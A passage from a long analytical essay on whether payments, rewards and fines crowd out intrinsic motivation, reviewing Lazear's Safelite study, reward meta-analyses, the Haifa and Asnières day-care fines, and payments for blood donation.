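where W is the guaranteed wage, e is the number of windscreens fitted, b is the rate for each one, and K is a fixed deduction. Take an invented case with a guarantee of $90 a day, a rate of $25 and a deduction of $10. A worker who fits four windscreens earns 4 × 25 − 10 = $90, the same as the guarantee, so the first four bring in nothing extra. A fifth brings in another $25. Slow workers have no reason to change, while fast ones have a good reason to speed up.

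Output rose by 20 to 36 percent, depending on what Lazear held constant. More than half of the gain came from the same workers fitting more windscreens. The rest came from changes in the workforce, as productive workers became less likely to leave and the company found it easier to hire others like them. Absenteeism also fell. Workers' pay rose by about half the value of their own extra output.

Lazear concludes that the data "unambiguously" refute claims by sociologists and others that monetary incentives may reduce output. The data do refute the claim that such incentives always reduce output, but few researchers hold that view. Safelite's workers were already working for money, so the company changed how it paid them rather than starting to pay for something they had done for free. It also seems unlikely that many of them felt a moral duty to fit extra windscreens. In Lazear's model, all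 hourly workers do exactly the minimum the company requires, which leaves no extra effort for a payment to crowd out.

Some workers may still have lost pride or enjoyment in the job. A strong price effect would have hidden this, and Lazear counted windscreens but did not measure why people worked. Detecting such a loss would require seeing how hard the same people worked after the piece rates ended.

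Conditions at Safelite also suited piece rates unusually well. According to Living Economics, an educational website, a computer system traced each faulty job to the installer, who had to fix it at his own expense, so rushing did not pay. Blood banks in Titmuss's day had no such safeguard because they had no practical way to test blood for hepatitis.

### What the sceptics concede and what would count against them

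Solow grants that economic reasoning "applies only where economic motives predominate". He criticises Cooper and Culyer for assuming that doctors save blood only when they have to pay for it. He also agrees that a market which destroyed more altruism than it saved would be a false economy, but he doesn't think Titmuss showed that this happens. Lazear makes the smaller concession that his evidence does not mean piece rates are good for every firm, since hourly wages may cost less to monitor and may lead to better work.

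Arrow's argument would fail if offering payment reduced the number of people who gave blood, even though they could refuse the money. Trials that randomly offer some people payment can test this. The charity collectors already come close to a counterexample, since any pair could have ignored the 1 percent payment and collected as much as before.

A loss of interest that satiation and contrast could not explain would be the strongest evidence against the behaviourists' view. To test for one, researchers would have to reward people many times, make sure they did no more of the activity than an unrewarded group, and wait long enough for any disappointment to fade. If the rewarded people still did less of the activity, and also avoided similar activities that had never earned them anything, it would be hard to deny that the rewards had reduced their interest.

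Sceptics can always answer that a payment that backfired was too small, but "too small" is hard to define. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that a professor who has to move to a smaller office might resent a raise of $200 a month more than no compensation at all, although $200 is not a trivial sum. If "too small" means any amount that backfires, no result could count against the sceptics, so they have to name a sufficient amount before the experiment begins.

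This defence fits the Haifa fine poorly, because Gneezy and Rustichini describe the fine as "relatively small but not insignificant". A sceptic would do better to use the information view, which holds that parents responded to incentives throughout.

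## Whether pooled experiments show that rewards reduce intrinsic motivation

By the late 1990s, psychologists had run more than a hundred experiments on whether rewards reduce later interest in an activity. Most were small and their results conflicted, so both Deci's camp and the behaviourists used meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies.

The experiments measured interest in different units, such as seconds spent on a puzzle or the share of playtime spent drawing. Reviewers therefore convert each result to an effect size, d, which is the average of the rewarded group minus the average of the unrewarded group, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. A negative d means that rewarded people showed less interest afterwards. When reviewers average these values, they give more weight to large studies because chance affects their results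 less. If the weight is proportional to the number of people, an experiment with 200 people counts about eight times as much as one with 24.

Reviewers mostly agree about this arithmetic, but not about which experiments belong in the same average. Suppose there were ten experiments of equal size. In four, people were paid for taking part in an enjoyable task, and d was −0.4 in each. In two others, people were praised for an enjoyable task, and in the last four they were rewarded for a dull one. In each of these six, d was 0.3. The average of all ten is 0.02, which looks like no effect. The average for the enjoyable tasks is −0.17, and the average for payment on enjoyable tasks is −0.4. A reviewer could honestly report any of these averages, and readers would draw different conclusions from each.

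### The rival reviews

In *Cognitive Evaluation Theory*, Rummel and Feinberg (1988) did one of the first meta-analyses of these experiments and confined their conclusion to "strictly defined parameters". In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled 96 experiments and found that rewards did not reduce intrinsic motivation overall. The one exception was that people spent slightly less free-choice time on a task when they had expected a tangible reward just for doing it. Cameron and Pierce thought teachers could easily avoid this effect.

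Deci, Koestner and Ryan replied in 1999 with *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, which covered 128 studies. They found that free-choice time fell when a reward depended on taking part in the task (d = −0.40), finishing it (−0.36) or doing it well (−0.28). Praise increased free-choice time. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), they called Cameron and Pierce's review "seriously flawed".

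The results differ partly because Cameron and Pierce averaged experiments on dull tasks together with experiments on enjoyable ones. Deci's team left dull tasks out of its main analysis because a reward can't reduce interest people never had. That exclusion makes sense for testing cognitive evaluation theory, whose claim about harm concerns activities people already enjoy. But a teacher thinking of giving stickers in every lesson, including the ones on multiplication tables, also needs to know how rewards affect interest in dull tasks.

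Cameron and Pierce's overall average also combined praise with tangible rewards, and surprise rewards with promised ones. Cognitive evaluation theory does not predict harm from surprise rewards or ordinary praise, so including them raises the average without providing evidence against the theory. Cameron and Pierce also excluded some extreme results as outliers, whereas Deci's team first looked for features of the experiments that might explain them.

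Cameron, Banko and Pierce accepted part of this criticism in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* (2001), where they analysed dull and enjoyable tasks separately. On dull tasks, people who had received rewards later spent more free time on the task than unrewarded people did. This could be crowding in, since a reward may get someone to give a dull task a proper try. But unrewarded people probably spend little free time on a dull task, which leaves little room for a reward to reduce it, so a harmful effect might not show up in the free-choice measure.

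The two sides came closer to agreeing about enjoyable tasks once these were analyzed separately, but they still classified rewards differently. Deci's team grouped rewards by what people had to do to get them, and found that every type that required doing the task reduced intrinsic motivation. Cameron, Banko and Pierce grouped rewards by how closely they were tied to the level of performance. They found that loosely tied rewards reduced intrinsic motivation, while closely tied ones left it the same as or higher than in an unrewarded group.

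Some rewards fit more than one category. In 1971, Deci paid his students $1 for each puzzle they solved. One reviewer could call this a payment for completion, because a student had to finish a puzzle to get the money. Another could call it a payment for performance, because better solvers earned more. That choice determines which category's average Deci's negative result counts toward. These reviewers had all taken a side on the theory already and could see the results while sorting the studies. Even if they sorted the studies in good faith, their categories are weaker evidence than categories chosen in advance would be.

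### What an effect of −0.4 looks like

Suppose unrewarded children spend an average of 4 minutes of an 8-minute break on a puzzle, with a standard deviation of 2.5 minutes. A d of −0.4 means that rewarded children spend an average of 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 minute less, or 3 minutes. The same d would mean a larger loss in minutes if the children's times varied more.

The two groups would still overlap a great deal. If puzzle times follow a bell-shaped curve, about 66 percent of rewarded children would spend less time on the puzzle than the average unrewarded child, compared with 50 percent if the reward had no effect. If one child were picked at random from each group, the rewarded child would spend longer on the puzzle about 39 percent of the time. A teacher could not detect an effect of this size by watching one child, but it could matter across a school.

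### What people do and what they report

The largest recent review, Lehtivuori's University of Turku doctoral dissertation *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (2023), pooled 142 randomised laboratory experiments from 125 published articles. Rewards reduced intrinsic motivation on the free-choice measure, with an effect size of d = −0.28 for all rewards together and −0.39 for tangible ones. Surprise rewards (−0.04) and rewards that did not depend on doing the task (0.10) had no significant effect.

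Many of the experiments also asked people how interesting or enjoyable they had found the task. Their answers changed much less than their behaviour, as the following effect sizes show:

| Reward | Free choice, Deci, Koestner and Ryan | Free choice, Lehtivuori | Self-reported interest, Deci, Koestner and Ryan | Self-reported interest, Lehtivuori |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For taking part | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.15 | −0.16 |
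| For finishing | −0.36 | −0.48 | −0.17 | Not significant |
| For doing well | −0.28 | −0.24 | Not significant | 0.11 |
| Praise | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

The close match between the two reviews adds less support than it may seem to, because they cover many of the same experiments and Lehtivuori sorted rewards into the categories that Deci's team had used. The match does show that the free-choice result does not depend on how one team did its calculations.

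People who were paid for doing well on a task later spent less time on it than unpaid people when they were free to choose what to do, which supports Deci. Yet in Lehtivuori's review they rated the task slightly more interesting, which supports the behaviourists. Reviewers could therefore disagree about whether this kind of payment is harmful, depending on whether they trust behaviour or ratings.

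The ratings may be a poor measure of interest, because people may give polite answers or not know how interested they were. But random error in the ratings can't explain much of the gap between the two measures. If free-choice time measured interest perfectly, random error would have to make up about 85 percent of the variation in ratings to shrink the effect of paying people for taking part from −0.42 to −0.16. Random error also wouldn't turn a negative effect of payment for doing well into a positive one, because it can only shrink an average effect toward zero. These comparisons are rough, because not every experiment used both measures.

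Free-choice time may also reflect things other than interest. Contrast or satiation could lead a student to skip the next puzzle but still rate the puzzles as enjoyable.

Alternatively, rewards may affect how much people want to do something without affecting how much they like it. A student might feel less drawn to start a puzzle but enjoy it as much as ever after starting. Free-choice time would then fall while ratings stayed the same. This would still be a loss of motivation in the ordinary sense.

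The self-reports are especially a problem for the overjustification explanation. If rewarded people conclude that they do not much like an activity, they should clearly report liking it less. The effect of −0.16 for rewards for taking part is in the predicted direction but less than half the size of the change in behaviour.

### Rewards in the workplace

Lehtivuori also pooled 42 samples of workers from 35 articles and found no significant overall association between rewards and intrinsic motivation. Workers with higher base salaries reported slightly more intrinsic motivation (a correlation of 0.19). For performance pay, the correlation was 0.05, which was not significantly different from zero, and results varied greatly between samples. Where workers experienced performance pay as more controlling than informative, the correlation was −0.10. Cognitive evaluation theory predicts a negative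 correlation in this case, but one this weak accounts for only 1 percent of the differences in intrinsic motivation between workers.

These studies observed existing pay arrangements and did not assign workers to them at random. Well-paid jobs may also be more interesting, which would explain the result for salaries even if money had no effect on motivation. Employers may offer bonuses mainly for work that people would otherwise avoid, as Bénabou and Tirole suggest, which would make performance pay look more harmful than it is. The lack of an overall association is therefore weak evidence that pay does no harm.

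The workplace studies also measured something different. Laboratory participants answer questions about one puzzle shortly after the payment has ended, whereas workers usually answer questions about their whole job while they are still being paid for it. Workers could have lost some interest in one part of the job without this showing in their answers about the whole job. Lehtivuori adds that laboratory participants often receive their reward soon after the task, while workers may wait much longer for theirs.

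An average near zero can also result from opposite effects in different kinds of work. Saini, Uppal and Howard (2025) distinguished work in which people have to work out their own solutions from work with a more fixed procedure. In the first kind, workers who found financial incentives more conspicuous reported less intrinsic motivation, whether or not the money depended on performance, and more frustration of their need for autonomy. In more routine work, the results differed considerably between the two pay systems. This fits the idea that money does more harm where people value their freedom to decide how to work, although these too are associations between what workers reported.

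### Small samples and unpublished results

If researchers publish experiments that find crowding out and abandon those that do not, a meta-analysis will exaggerate the effect, however carefully the reviewer averages the results. This is called publication bias. It includes choices within a study, such as reporting only the measure that gave a clear result.

Selective publication exaggerates effects most when experiments are small. *Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) reports that Esteves-Sorenson and Broce surveyed 82 papers on related questions and found that the median experiment had 15 people in each condition. If the true effect of a reward is −0.4, an experiment with two groups of 15 has less than a one in five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Only an estimate of about −0.75 or stronger would be significant. If journals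 published only significant results from experiments of this size, the average published effect would be nearly twice the true effect, or more.

The free-choice literature is clearly not that selective, since its average effects are well below 0.75 in size and its reviews include many non-significant results. Deci's team also drew on unpublished dissertations, and Cameron, Banko and Pierce included at least a dozen. Students have to submit a dissertation even if the experiment finds nothing, so dissertations should be less affected by selection, but including them does not recover experiments that nobody wrote up.

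Cala and colleagues wrote in 2022 that none of the psychology meta-analyses had corrected for publication bias. Lehtivuori's dissertation, which appeared later, includes only peer-reviewed articles, so its averages leave out any experiments that were unpublished or reported only in a thesis. Its overall estimate is still close to that of Deci's team, which is some reassurance that the results in the unpublished dissertations were not very different.

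The direction of the bias is also hard to guess. Deci's result became famous because it was surprising, so researchers who found the same effect had something interesting to publish. But after 1994, a result showing no harm could also be interesting, because it supported one side of a public dispute. Correcting for the bias would require estimating it from the data, as Cala and colleagues did for a different question.

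New experiments would provide a better test, particularly if researchers registered their measure and analysis beforehand. A limited search in October 2026 found no preregistered direct replication of the free-choice effect in the laboratory, though one may exist. A related finding has been replicated. FORRT's *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that Holzmeister and colleagues successfully replicated an online experiment by Chao (2017) in 2024. They recruited enough people to have a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect two-thirds as large as the original. But the experiment was about giving to charity, so it does not show whether people lose interest in a puzzle once a reward ends.

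### Performance while the incentive is in place

Employers and schools often care more about how well people perform while a reward is on offer than about what they do after it ends. But meta-analyses of performance can't settle the dispute between Deci and the behaviourists, though both sides cite them, because the price effect can raise performance even when intrinsic motivation has fallen.

*Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) argues that the dispute over whether rewards reduce intrinsic motivation has distracted researchers from performance. Nine earlier meta-analyses had addressed that dispute, but none had examined how much intrinsic motivation matters for performance. The paper also points out that most evidence for crowding out comes from tasks that were already fun, unlike much of what people do at school or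 work. In a survey it cites, 550 employees ranked good wages first among the things that motivated them and interesting work fifth.

One meta-analysis pooled 183 samples from schools, workplaces and physical activities, covering more than 212,000 people. People with more intrinsic motivation tended to perform better, with or without an incentive, and the correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.45. Intrinsic motivation predicted quality better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted quantity. A bonus may therefore work better for getting more boxes packed than for getting a better design. These correlations don't show that motivation caused the better performance, since people may also come to enjoy what they are good at.

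Intrinsic motivation predicted performance less well when an incentive depended directly on performance. Cerasoli and colleagues describe this as happening in a "crowding out" fashion, but it need not involve any loss of motivation. For example, two workers might earn an hourly wage for packing boxes. One enjoys the work and packs 10 boxes an hour, while the other is bored and packs 4. When their employer starts to pay for each box, the first packs 11 an hour and the second packs 10. Enjoyment now makes little difference to output because the bored worker has another reason to work, although the first worker enjoys the job as much as before.

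Earlier reviews disagreed about how financial incentives affect performance on interesting tasks. Weibel and colleagues reported in 2010 that incentives reduced it, while Kim and colleagues reported in 2022 that they improved it. Cerasoli and colleagues object that the 2010 review relied on outsiders' ratings of how interesting a task was, which may not match the participants' own feelings. For example, someone who likes sorting things may enjoy a filing job that a researcher rated as dull.

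Cala and colleagues, in a discussion paper for the Centre for Economic Policy Research, turned to experiments published in economics journals, which the earlier reviews had mostly left out. They collected 1,568 estimates from 44 studies and converted them to partial correlations, using the formula

partial correlation = t / √(t² + df),

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error and df is the number of degrees of freedom, which grows with the number of observations. An estimate with a t of 2 and 396 degrees of freedom, for example, becomes 2/√400 = 0.1. Most of the studies had typical values between 0 and 0.2.

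A funnel plot graphs each estimate against its precision. Without publication bias, the estimates should spread out evenly on both sides of the average, more widely where precision is low. In the plot the researchers published on VoxEU, many of the expected negative estimates are missing. Economists generally expect incentives to work, so they may have distrusted or dropped negative results.

To correct for this, the researchers first fitted a straight line relating the estimates to their standard errors:

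estimate = corrected average + bias × standard error.

Suppose incentives have no effect, but researchers report only estimates that are about twice their standard error. Small studies with a standard error of 0.10 would then report about 0.20, and large ones with a standard error of 0.02 about 0.04. The average of these estimates is 0.12, but a line through them reaches the true effect, zero, when the standard error is zero. The method assumes that the true effect is not larger in small studies, as it might be if they controlled more closely what participants do. Cala and colleagues therefore also used several methods that relax the assumptions behind the straight line, and obtained similar results.

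After correction, the average effect in field experiments was close to zero. It was negligible for appealing and unappealing tasks, for large and small rewards, and for school grades, work and prosocial behaviour such as giving blood. Laboratory experiments, which supplied 23 percent of the estimates, had a corrected partial correlation of 0.07, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.14. Between two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.07 corresponds to a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of output is half its average, that is about 7 percent more output.

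An average effect near zero is a problem for economists who expect incentives to improve performance in general. It makes Safelite look less typical, but it does not contradict Lazear's evidence from the company, since the average can include workplaces where piece rates work well.

The result is not clear evidence of crowding out either. If crowding out had cancelled the price effect, incentives should have worked better on unappealing tasks, where there is less enjoyment to lose. Cala and colleagues found little sign of this. They suggest that some people may enjoy tasks that researchers call unappealing, or that thinking about the reward may distract people from the task. Poor measurement could also have made real effects look smaller. The experiments' performance data alone can't show which of these explanations is right.

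### What both sides accept and what remains to be tested

Both camps accept that people spend less free time on an enjoyable activity after being promised a tangible reward just for taking part. They also agree that praise usually increases interest, and neither expects rewards to destroy interest in a task that was already dull. They disagree mainly about rewards for doing well. In 2025, Bardach and Murayama still described research on rewards in learning as divided.

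A new meta-analysis of the same experiments is unlikely to resolve the disagreement about rewards for doing well, because the reviewer would again have to choose how to classify them. A better approach would be for researchers from both camps to design one large experiment together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. They could randomly assign people who do well at an enjoyable task to one of four groups:

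- one that hears nothing about its performance and receives no money
- one that learns it did well
- one that learns it did well and receives a payment it had been promised for doing so
- one that learns it did well and receives the same payment as a surprise

The second and third groups would get the same information about their ability, so any difference between them would come from the promised money. The fourth group would show whether the effect depends on the promise or only on the payment. The researchers would keep time on the task equal across the groups and measure free-choice time and self-reported interest the next day and again a month later.

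The experiment would need about 525 people in each group, or 2,100 in total, to have a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of −0.2, which is half the pooled estimate for rewards for taking part. If people promised payment still spent less time on the task after a month than people who were only told they did well, behaviourists would find it hard to attribute the difference to satiation or contrast. If the two groups spent the same time on it, that would cast doubt on Deci's claim about rewards for doing well, though not necessarily on his claim about rewards for taking part.

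## Whether fines have increased lateness outside the first day-care study

The claim that a fine can make people arrive later rested at first on a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, whereas psychologists could pool more than a hundred experiments on rewards and interest. Some people also doubted the Haifa evidence.

### Rubinstein's doubts about the records

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein criticised the Haifa study in *Discussion of “Behavioral Economics”* (2006), using it as an example of behavioural economists accepting "sexy" results too readily. He described Israel as a country "where rules are rarely enforced" and doubted that the experiment had run as reported, so he asked how the researchers had collected their data. He said that nobody had tried to check the research assistants' records and that he could not get permission to talk to the teachers. Econlib, an economics website,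 had quoted the main passages of his commentary in October 2005.

He blamed the authors, referees who trust authors' data, himself for not having written a comment, and the colleagues who had publicised the paper uncritically. One of these colleagues, whom he quotes, had described a single centre that charged parents for each minute of lateness, when six centres had charged a flat NIS 10.

Careless recording errors spread evenly over the 20 weeks would not have made lateness appear to double, but errors that began with the fine could have. Once a centre has to bill late parents, its staff have a reason to note delays they previously left unrecorded, and more careful counting can look like more lateness. The weekly counts don't fit this explanation well, because billing began at once while the counts climbed over about a month and stayed high after billing stopped. Still, this only makes one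 kind of error unlikely, and having an outsider check the records would have been far better.

### The second day-care study

Gneezy and Rustichini responded by running the experiment again. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), their short unpublished note, describes ten centres over 18 weeks. Six of the centres introduced the same NIS 10 fine. Gneezy and Rustichini recorded how often each family came late, whereas the earlier study had only a weekly figure for each centre. At Rubinstein's suggestion, they also got the managers' permission for him to call and ask about the study.

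The note also addresses his remark about enforcement. One author interviewed some parents at random, and they said that the centres did collect the fine at the end of the month. The centres belonged to a private organisation that recommended either no fine or a fine of NIS 10, so managers might have chosen the same fine anyway.

Lateness rose in the six fined centres and stayed roughly constant in the other four. It rose further after the fine ended, and this further increase was statistically significant (p = 0.0045). Both the norm view and the information view predict a rise after a fine ends, which did not occur in the first study. But the last period lasted only three weeks, and lateness may have been drifting upwards anyway.

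In the family records, the same families tended to be late throughout, in fined and unfined centres alike. Under the fine, lateness increased most in families that had often been late before. This could mean that the fine mainly freed parents who already felt little duty to be punctual, or that every family's lateness doubled, since a rise from four late pickups to eight is larger than a rise from one to two.

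The note is weak evidence. Gneezy and Rustichini write that the fine began "at the beginning of the fourth week", but they count four weeks without a fine and start the fined period in week 5. If the fine began in week 4, they included a fined week in the baseline. They give charts and test results but no table of averages, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

Their main test compares lateness at the fined centres before and during the fine, and gives a p-value below 0.00001. A test that counts each of the six centres once cannot give so small a value. Even if lateness rose in all six, a signed-rank test on the centres' averages would give p = 0.03. The authors must have counted weeks or families separately, as if a centre's lateness in one week were unrelated to its lateness in the next. They concede that such tests are "not entirely correct" and write that a more detailed analysis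 is in preparation, but none seems to have appeared.

So the second study makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke. It is a weaker answer to Rubinstein, because the same two researchers ran both studies.

### The fine in Asnières-sur-Seine

In January 2013, Asnières-sur-Seine, a town of about 83,000 people near Paris, began fining parents who came late to its 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, found that lateness fell by about 40 percent.

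Lateness was already rare there. They estimated that parents were late for 0.6 percent of pickups, compared with about 5 percent in Haifa before the fine. The overtime cost the town only €9,000 in 2012, and the mayor argued for the fine mainly on behalf of the staff. He told the council about a parent who was seen shopping in a supermarket, then arrived an hour late and did not apologise.

A working group of parents, centre directors, councillors and officials spent a year designing the scheme. Its first idea was a flat €10 for each half-hour, with exclusion possible from the third late pickup of the year. The final version was gentler on poor families and vaguer about exclusion:

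| | Haifa | Asnières-sur-Seine |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | NIS 10 for any delay over 10 minutes | €1 to €10 for each quarter-hour begun, depending on family income and size |
| Leniency | No charge for delays up to 10 minutes | No charge for a first delay of up to 15 minutes, unless the family is late again that school year |
| Further penalty | None announced | Possible exclusion for repeated lateness |
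| Preparation | A notice on the board | A year of consultation, then letters, posters and press coverage |
| Reason given | None, according to Deschamps and Pénin | Lateness disrupts the staff's work and family lives |

The directors recorded 1,156 late pickups in 2013, or about 96 a month. For 2012, Deschamps and Pénin could obtain complete records from only 11 centres, which had 659 late pickups between them. Scaling this up to 32 centres gave them about 159 a month.

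The 11 centres were not a random sample, and centres whose directors kept good records may have had more late pickups than others. As a rough check, their 157 late pickups from January to May 2013 scale up to 91 a month for the whole town, close to the 96 recorded that year, so they look fairly typical. Late pickups at these centres fell 42 percent, from 271 in the first five months of 2012 to 157 in the same months of 2013, a comparison that requires no scaling.

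Lateness fell in seven of the 11 centres, did not change in one and rose in three, including one where late pickups went from 14 to 30. Those three had reported some of the lowest figures in 2012, so they may have had an unusually good year, or their directors may not have recorded every late pickup.

Record-keeping changed along with the fine. From 2013, directors had to log every late pickup and have the adult sign for it. Deschamps and Pénin point out that directors may have reported too few late pickups in 2012, in which case the true fall in lateness was larger. But because an entry now led to a bill, directors might also have left out some late pickups by parents they sympathized with, which would make the true fall smaller.

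Deschamps and Pénin give inconsistent figures for how late parents came. They report that the average delay in the 11 centres fell from 14 minutes to 12.9, but their total of 2,555 minutes for early 2013, divided by 157 late pickups, gives an average of 16.3. The fine may have reduced the number of late pickups without shortening the delays.

The biggest weakness is the lack of a control group. All 32 centres introduced the fine on the same day, so nobody knows what would have happened without it. If lateness had fallen by 20 percent in similar centres that charged nothing, only about half of the drop in Asnières could be due to the scheme. The scheme also included new radio-controlled clocks and heavy publicity, either of which might have made parents more punctual. Because the fine was still in force when the data end, the case provides no evidence about what happens when a fine is withdrawn.

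Deschamps and Pénin credit the consultation, the appeal to respect for staff, and the design of the penalty, including the threat of exclusion. They accept that they cannot measure the effect of each separately, and add that people in France and Israel may differ in how much they tolerate lateness.

The size of the fine probably explains less than it first seems to. In France, a couple with two children paid €3 for each quarter-hour if both parents worked full time on the minimum wage. A 20-minute delay counted as two quarters and cost them €6, about 38 minutes of one parent's gross pay. In Haifa the same delay cost as much as 30 to 40 minutes of babysitting. The two fines were similar for a short delay by a low-paid family, but the French fine was much heavier for well-off families (€20 for 20 minutes) and for long delays.

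The threat of exclusion is a more promising explanation. The town of Asnières told parents that it might exclude persistent latecomers but did not say after how many fines, so parents could not assume that a fine was the worst that might happen. The town had not excluded anyone by the time Deschamps and Pénin wrote. Both a selfish parent and a considerate one who had just read how lateness affected the staff would have been more careful under this scheme, so the case cannot be used to choose between the information view and the norm view.

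### Asking people what they would do

Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a fine still a price?*, turned the Haifa experiment into a survey. People recruited through MTurk, a website for small paid tasks, read a description of a day-care centre and said how they would behave. Some read about one of two fines, and others about a measure that appealed to social norms. A second survey used the same approach to study honesty in reporting income for tax.

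Respondents predicted less lateness under a fine, both for themselves and for other people. When the imagined fine ended, their answers returned to the original level. Their stated reasons gave very little sign that a fine made social motives matter less. Their concerns about what the centre might do to late parents also did not change in the way the information view predicts.

These answers are predictions, and people may be bad at predicting how they would respond to a fine. Most students in Gneezy and Rustichini's test-payment experiment seemed to expect even a tiny incentive to work, and people who say in a survey that a fine would make them punctual may only be expressing the same belief. A survey also leaves out the waiting teacher and the weeks in which parents learn what a centre will tolerate. If lateness in Haifa rose because parents gradually tested the centre, a survey completed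 in one sitting could not have shown it.

But it would be inconsistent to dismiss Metcalf and colleagues on these grounds while accepting the Swiss siting survey as evidence that compensation weakens civic duty, since that survey also asked people about a situation they were not in. The new survey makes it less plausible that merely announcing a fine immediately changes how people see a duty. It is weaker evidence about what would happen in a real centre after three months.

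### Paying before or after taking

Teixeira's *Fines vs. Fees* (2024) reports an online experiment that used small amounts of real money. Each of 201 participants decided how many points to take from another person, in ten rounds without a penalty and ten with one. In the penalty rounds, taking any points cost 100 points, worth 50 pence. About half of the participants had to pay this as a fee before they could take anything, while for the others the program deducted it afterwards as a fine. Only one round counted for payment.

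A penalty makes people poorer as well as changing their motives, and Teixeira designed the rounds to separate the two effects. Suppose a participant has 100 points, the other person has 800, and she wants an even split. With no penalty, she takes 350 and both end up with 450. In another round she starts with 200 points but loses 100 if she takes anything. The penalty would leave her with 100 points to the other person's 800, so she should again take 350. If she takes more, the penalty seems to have changed how much she cares about the other person.

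Under both the fine and the fee, people took something less often, but when they did, they took more than in the matching round without a penalty. With the fine, these two effects roughly cancelled out, and the average amount taken did not change significantly. The fee stopped more people from taking than the fine did, so it reduced the average.

Participants also expected fewer people to take when there was a penalty, but rated taking a large amount as more appropriate than before. These shifts partly explained the changes in behaviour, but not the difference between the fee and the fine.

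Teixeira describes the larger amounts as crowding out and the people who stopped taking as crowding in. The evidence for crowding in is weaker, because a selfish person would also stop taking 50 points if it cost 100, simply because of the price. The better evidence is that the fee stopped more people than the fine did at the same cost. But the fee also came with an extra question, which asked participants whether they wanted to pay in order to take, and pausing to answer it could have made people reconsider without making them more generous.

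The larger amounts may also partly reflect who still took something under the penalty. Someone who would take only a little has no reason to accept a 100-point penalty for it, so the people who still take are those who want a lot. Teixeira reports that the increase remains after controlling for differences between individuals, which weakens this explanation.

Both penalties appeared in the program as "a price", so the experiment does not test whether the word "fine" conveys disapproval, as Sandel's distinction suggests it does. It does show why an average can mislead. A day-care fine might make some parents punctual and others later, so total lateness would depend on how many parents of each kind a centre had.

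### Features of a fine that may matter

A limited search in October 2026 found no field study of late pickups more recent than the one in Asnières, though there may well be some. Research on other behaviour mostly finds that fines deter. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, report that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine went up or when they were more likely to be caught. These drivers already faced a fine. People learn little from an increase in a known fine about what else might happen to them, and the increase does not put a price on a duty that had none, so neither the norm view nor the information view predicts that it will lead to more violations.

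Fines do not always backfire either. *Fines and progressive ideology promote social distancing* (2020) reports an online experiment with a near-representative sample of Americans during the pandemic. Introducing a fine clearly increased distancing, while informational messages had only a marginal effect. This is some reason to doubt that the letters and posters alone produced the result in Asnières. But participants in such an experiment have no teacher to feel guilty about, and they know exactly what the fine is.

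The most likely interpretation is that a fine increases lateness when it is small, flat and unexplained, and parents see no harsher penalty beyond it. The lack of a harsher penalty seems the most important of these, because Haifa and Asnières differed sharply on this but often charged similar amounts for a short delay. This is a guess based on two places that differed in many other ways. For example, parents in Asnières were far more punctual before the fine, and the town had already been sending letters to those who were late.

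### A trial that could separate them

A better test would randomly assign day-care centres to every combination of three measures: a small flat fine, a warning that repeated lateness may lead to exclusion, and a message about how lateness affects the staff. This makes eight groups, including a control group with none of the three. Sending the message by itself is practical. Kalil, Mayer and Gallegos, in *Using behavioral insights to increase attendance at subsidized preschool programs*, sent personalised texts to parents in Chicago, and their children attended on more days. A ninth group, with only a fine three times as large, would test the effect of the fine's size. Consultation took a year in Asnières, so it would need its own trial.

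Every centre should install the same electronic sign-out system well before the trial begins, so that the fine does not change how carefully anyone records late pickups. The system should record the length of each family's delays. The fine should run for at least 12 weeks, because lateness in Haifa took about a month to rise. The researchers would then withdraw the fine in a randomly chosen half of the fined centres and keep recording lateness in all of them for another 12 weeks.

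The increases at the six fined centres in Haifa suggest a standard deviation of about three late pickups a week. With that much variation, nine groups of 13 centres, or 117 in total, would give a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of four late pickups a week between any two groups. A difference of four is less than half the effect in Haifa. Where lateness is as rare as it was in Asnières, at about five late pickups a month in each centre, researchers would need to detect a smaller difference.

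The most informative comparison would be between centres that only warn of exclusion and centres that also charge the fine. Adding the fine should reduce lateness if the information view is right, but could still increase it if the norm view is right. The message about staff would also test the norm view. If a fine alone increases lateness because parents stop thinking about the teacher, a fine with a reminder of her should increase it less. If a fine alone reduced lateness, the Haifa result would probably be due to something about the centres there.

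## Whether payments reduce blood donation, vaccination and conservation

Many people who give blood, get vaccinated or leave a forest standing see it as a civic duty. These acts mostly help strangers, whereas the parents in Haifa owed punctuality to a few teachers they saw every day. Charities and governments have offered rewards for all three, so researchers can check whether payment makes people less willing to act, as Titmuss claimed, or simply gives them another reason to, as Arrow replied.

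### Cash for new blood donors in Gothenburg

*Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (Mellström and Johannesson, 2008) reports the full results of the experiment that Bénabou and Tirole had cited in support of image motivation. The experiment covered 262 students at Gothenburg University who had not given blood in the previous five years. (Bénabou and Tirole's figure of 238 presumably comes from an earlier draft.) Sweden does not allow blood banks to pay donors, and the payment offered was for the health examination that everyone must pass before donating.

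A nurse first told the students about blood donation. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three rooms, where each student filled in a questionnaire that included the offer. Students in the first room were offered no payment. In the second, those who took the examination would receive SEK 50, about $7. In the third, they could keep the SEK 50 or give it to a children's cancer charity. Those who agreed went by bus to the hospital, which took about half an hour in all.

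| Offer | All who agreed | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 43% | 52% | About a third |
| SEK 50 | 33% | 30% | About a third |
| SEK 50, to keep or give to charity | 44% | 53% | About a third |

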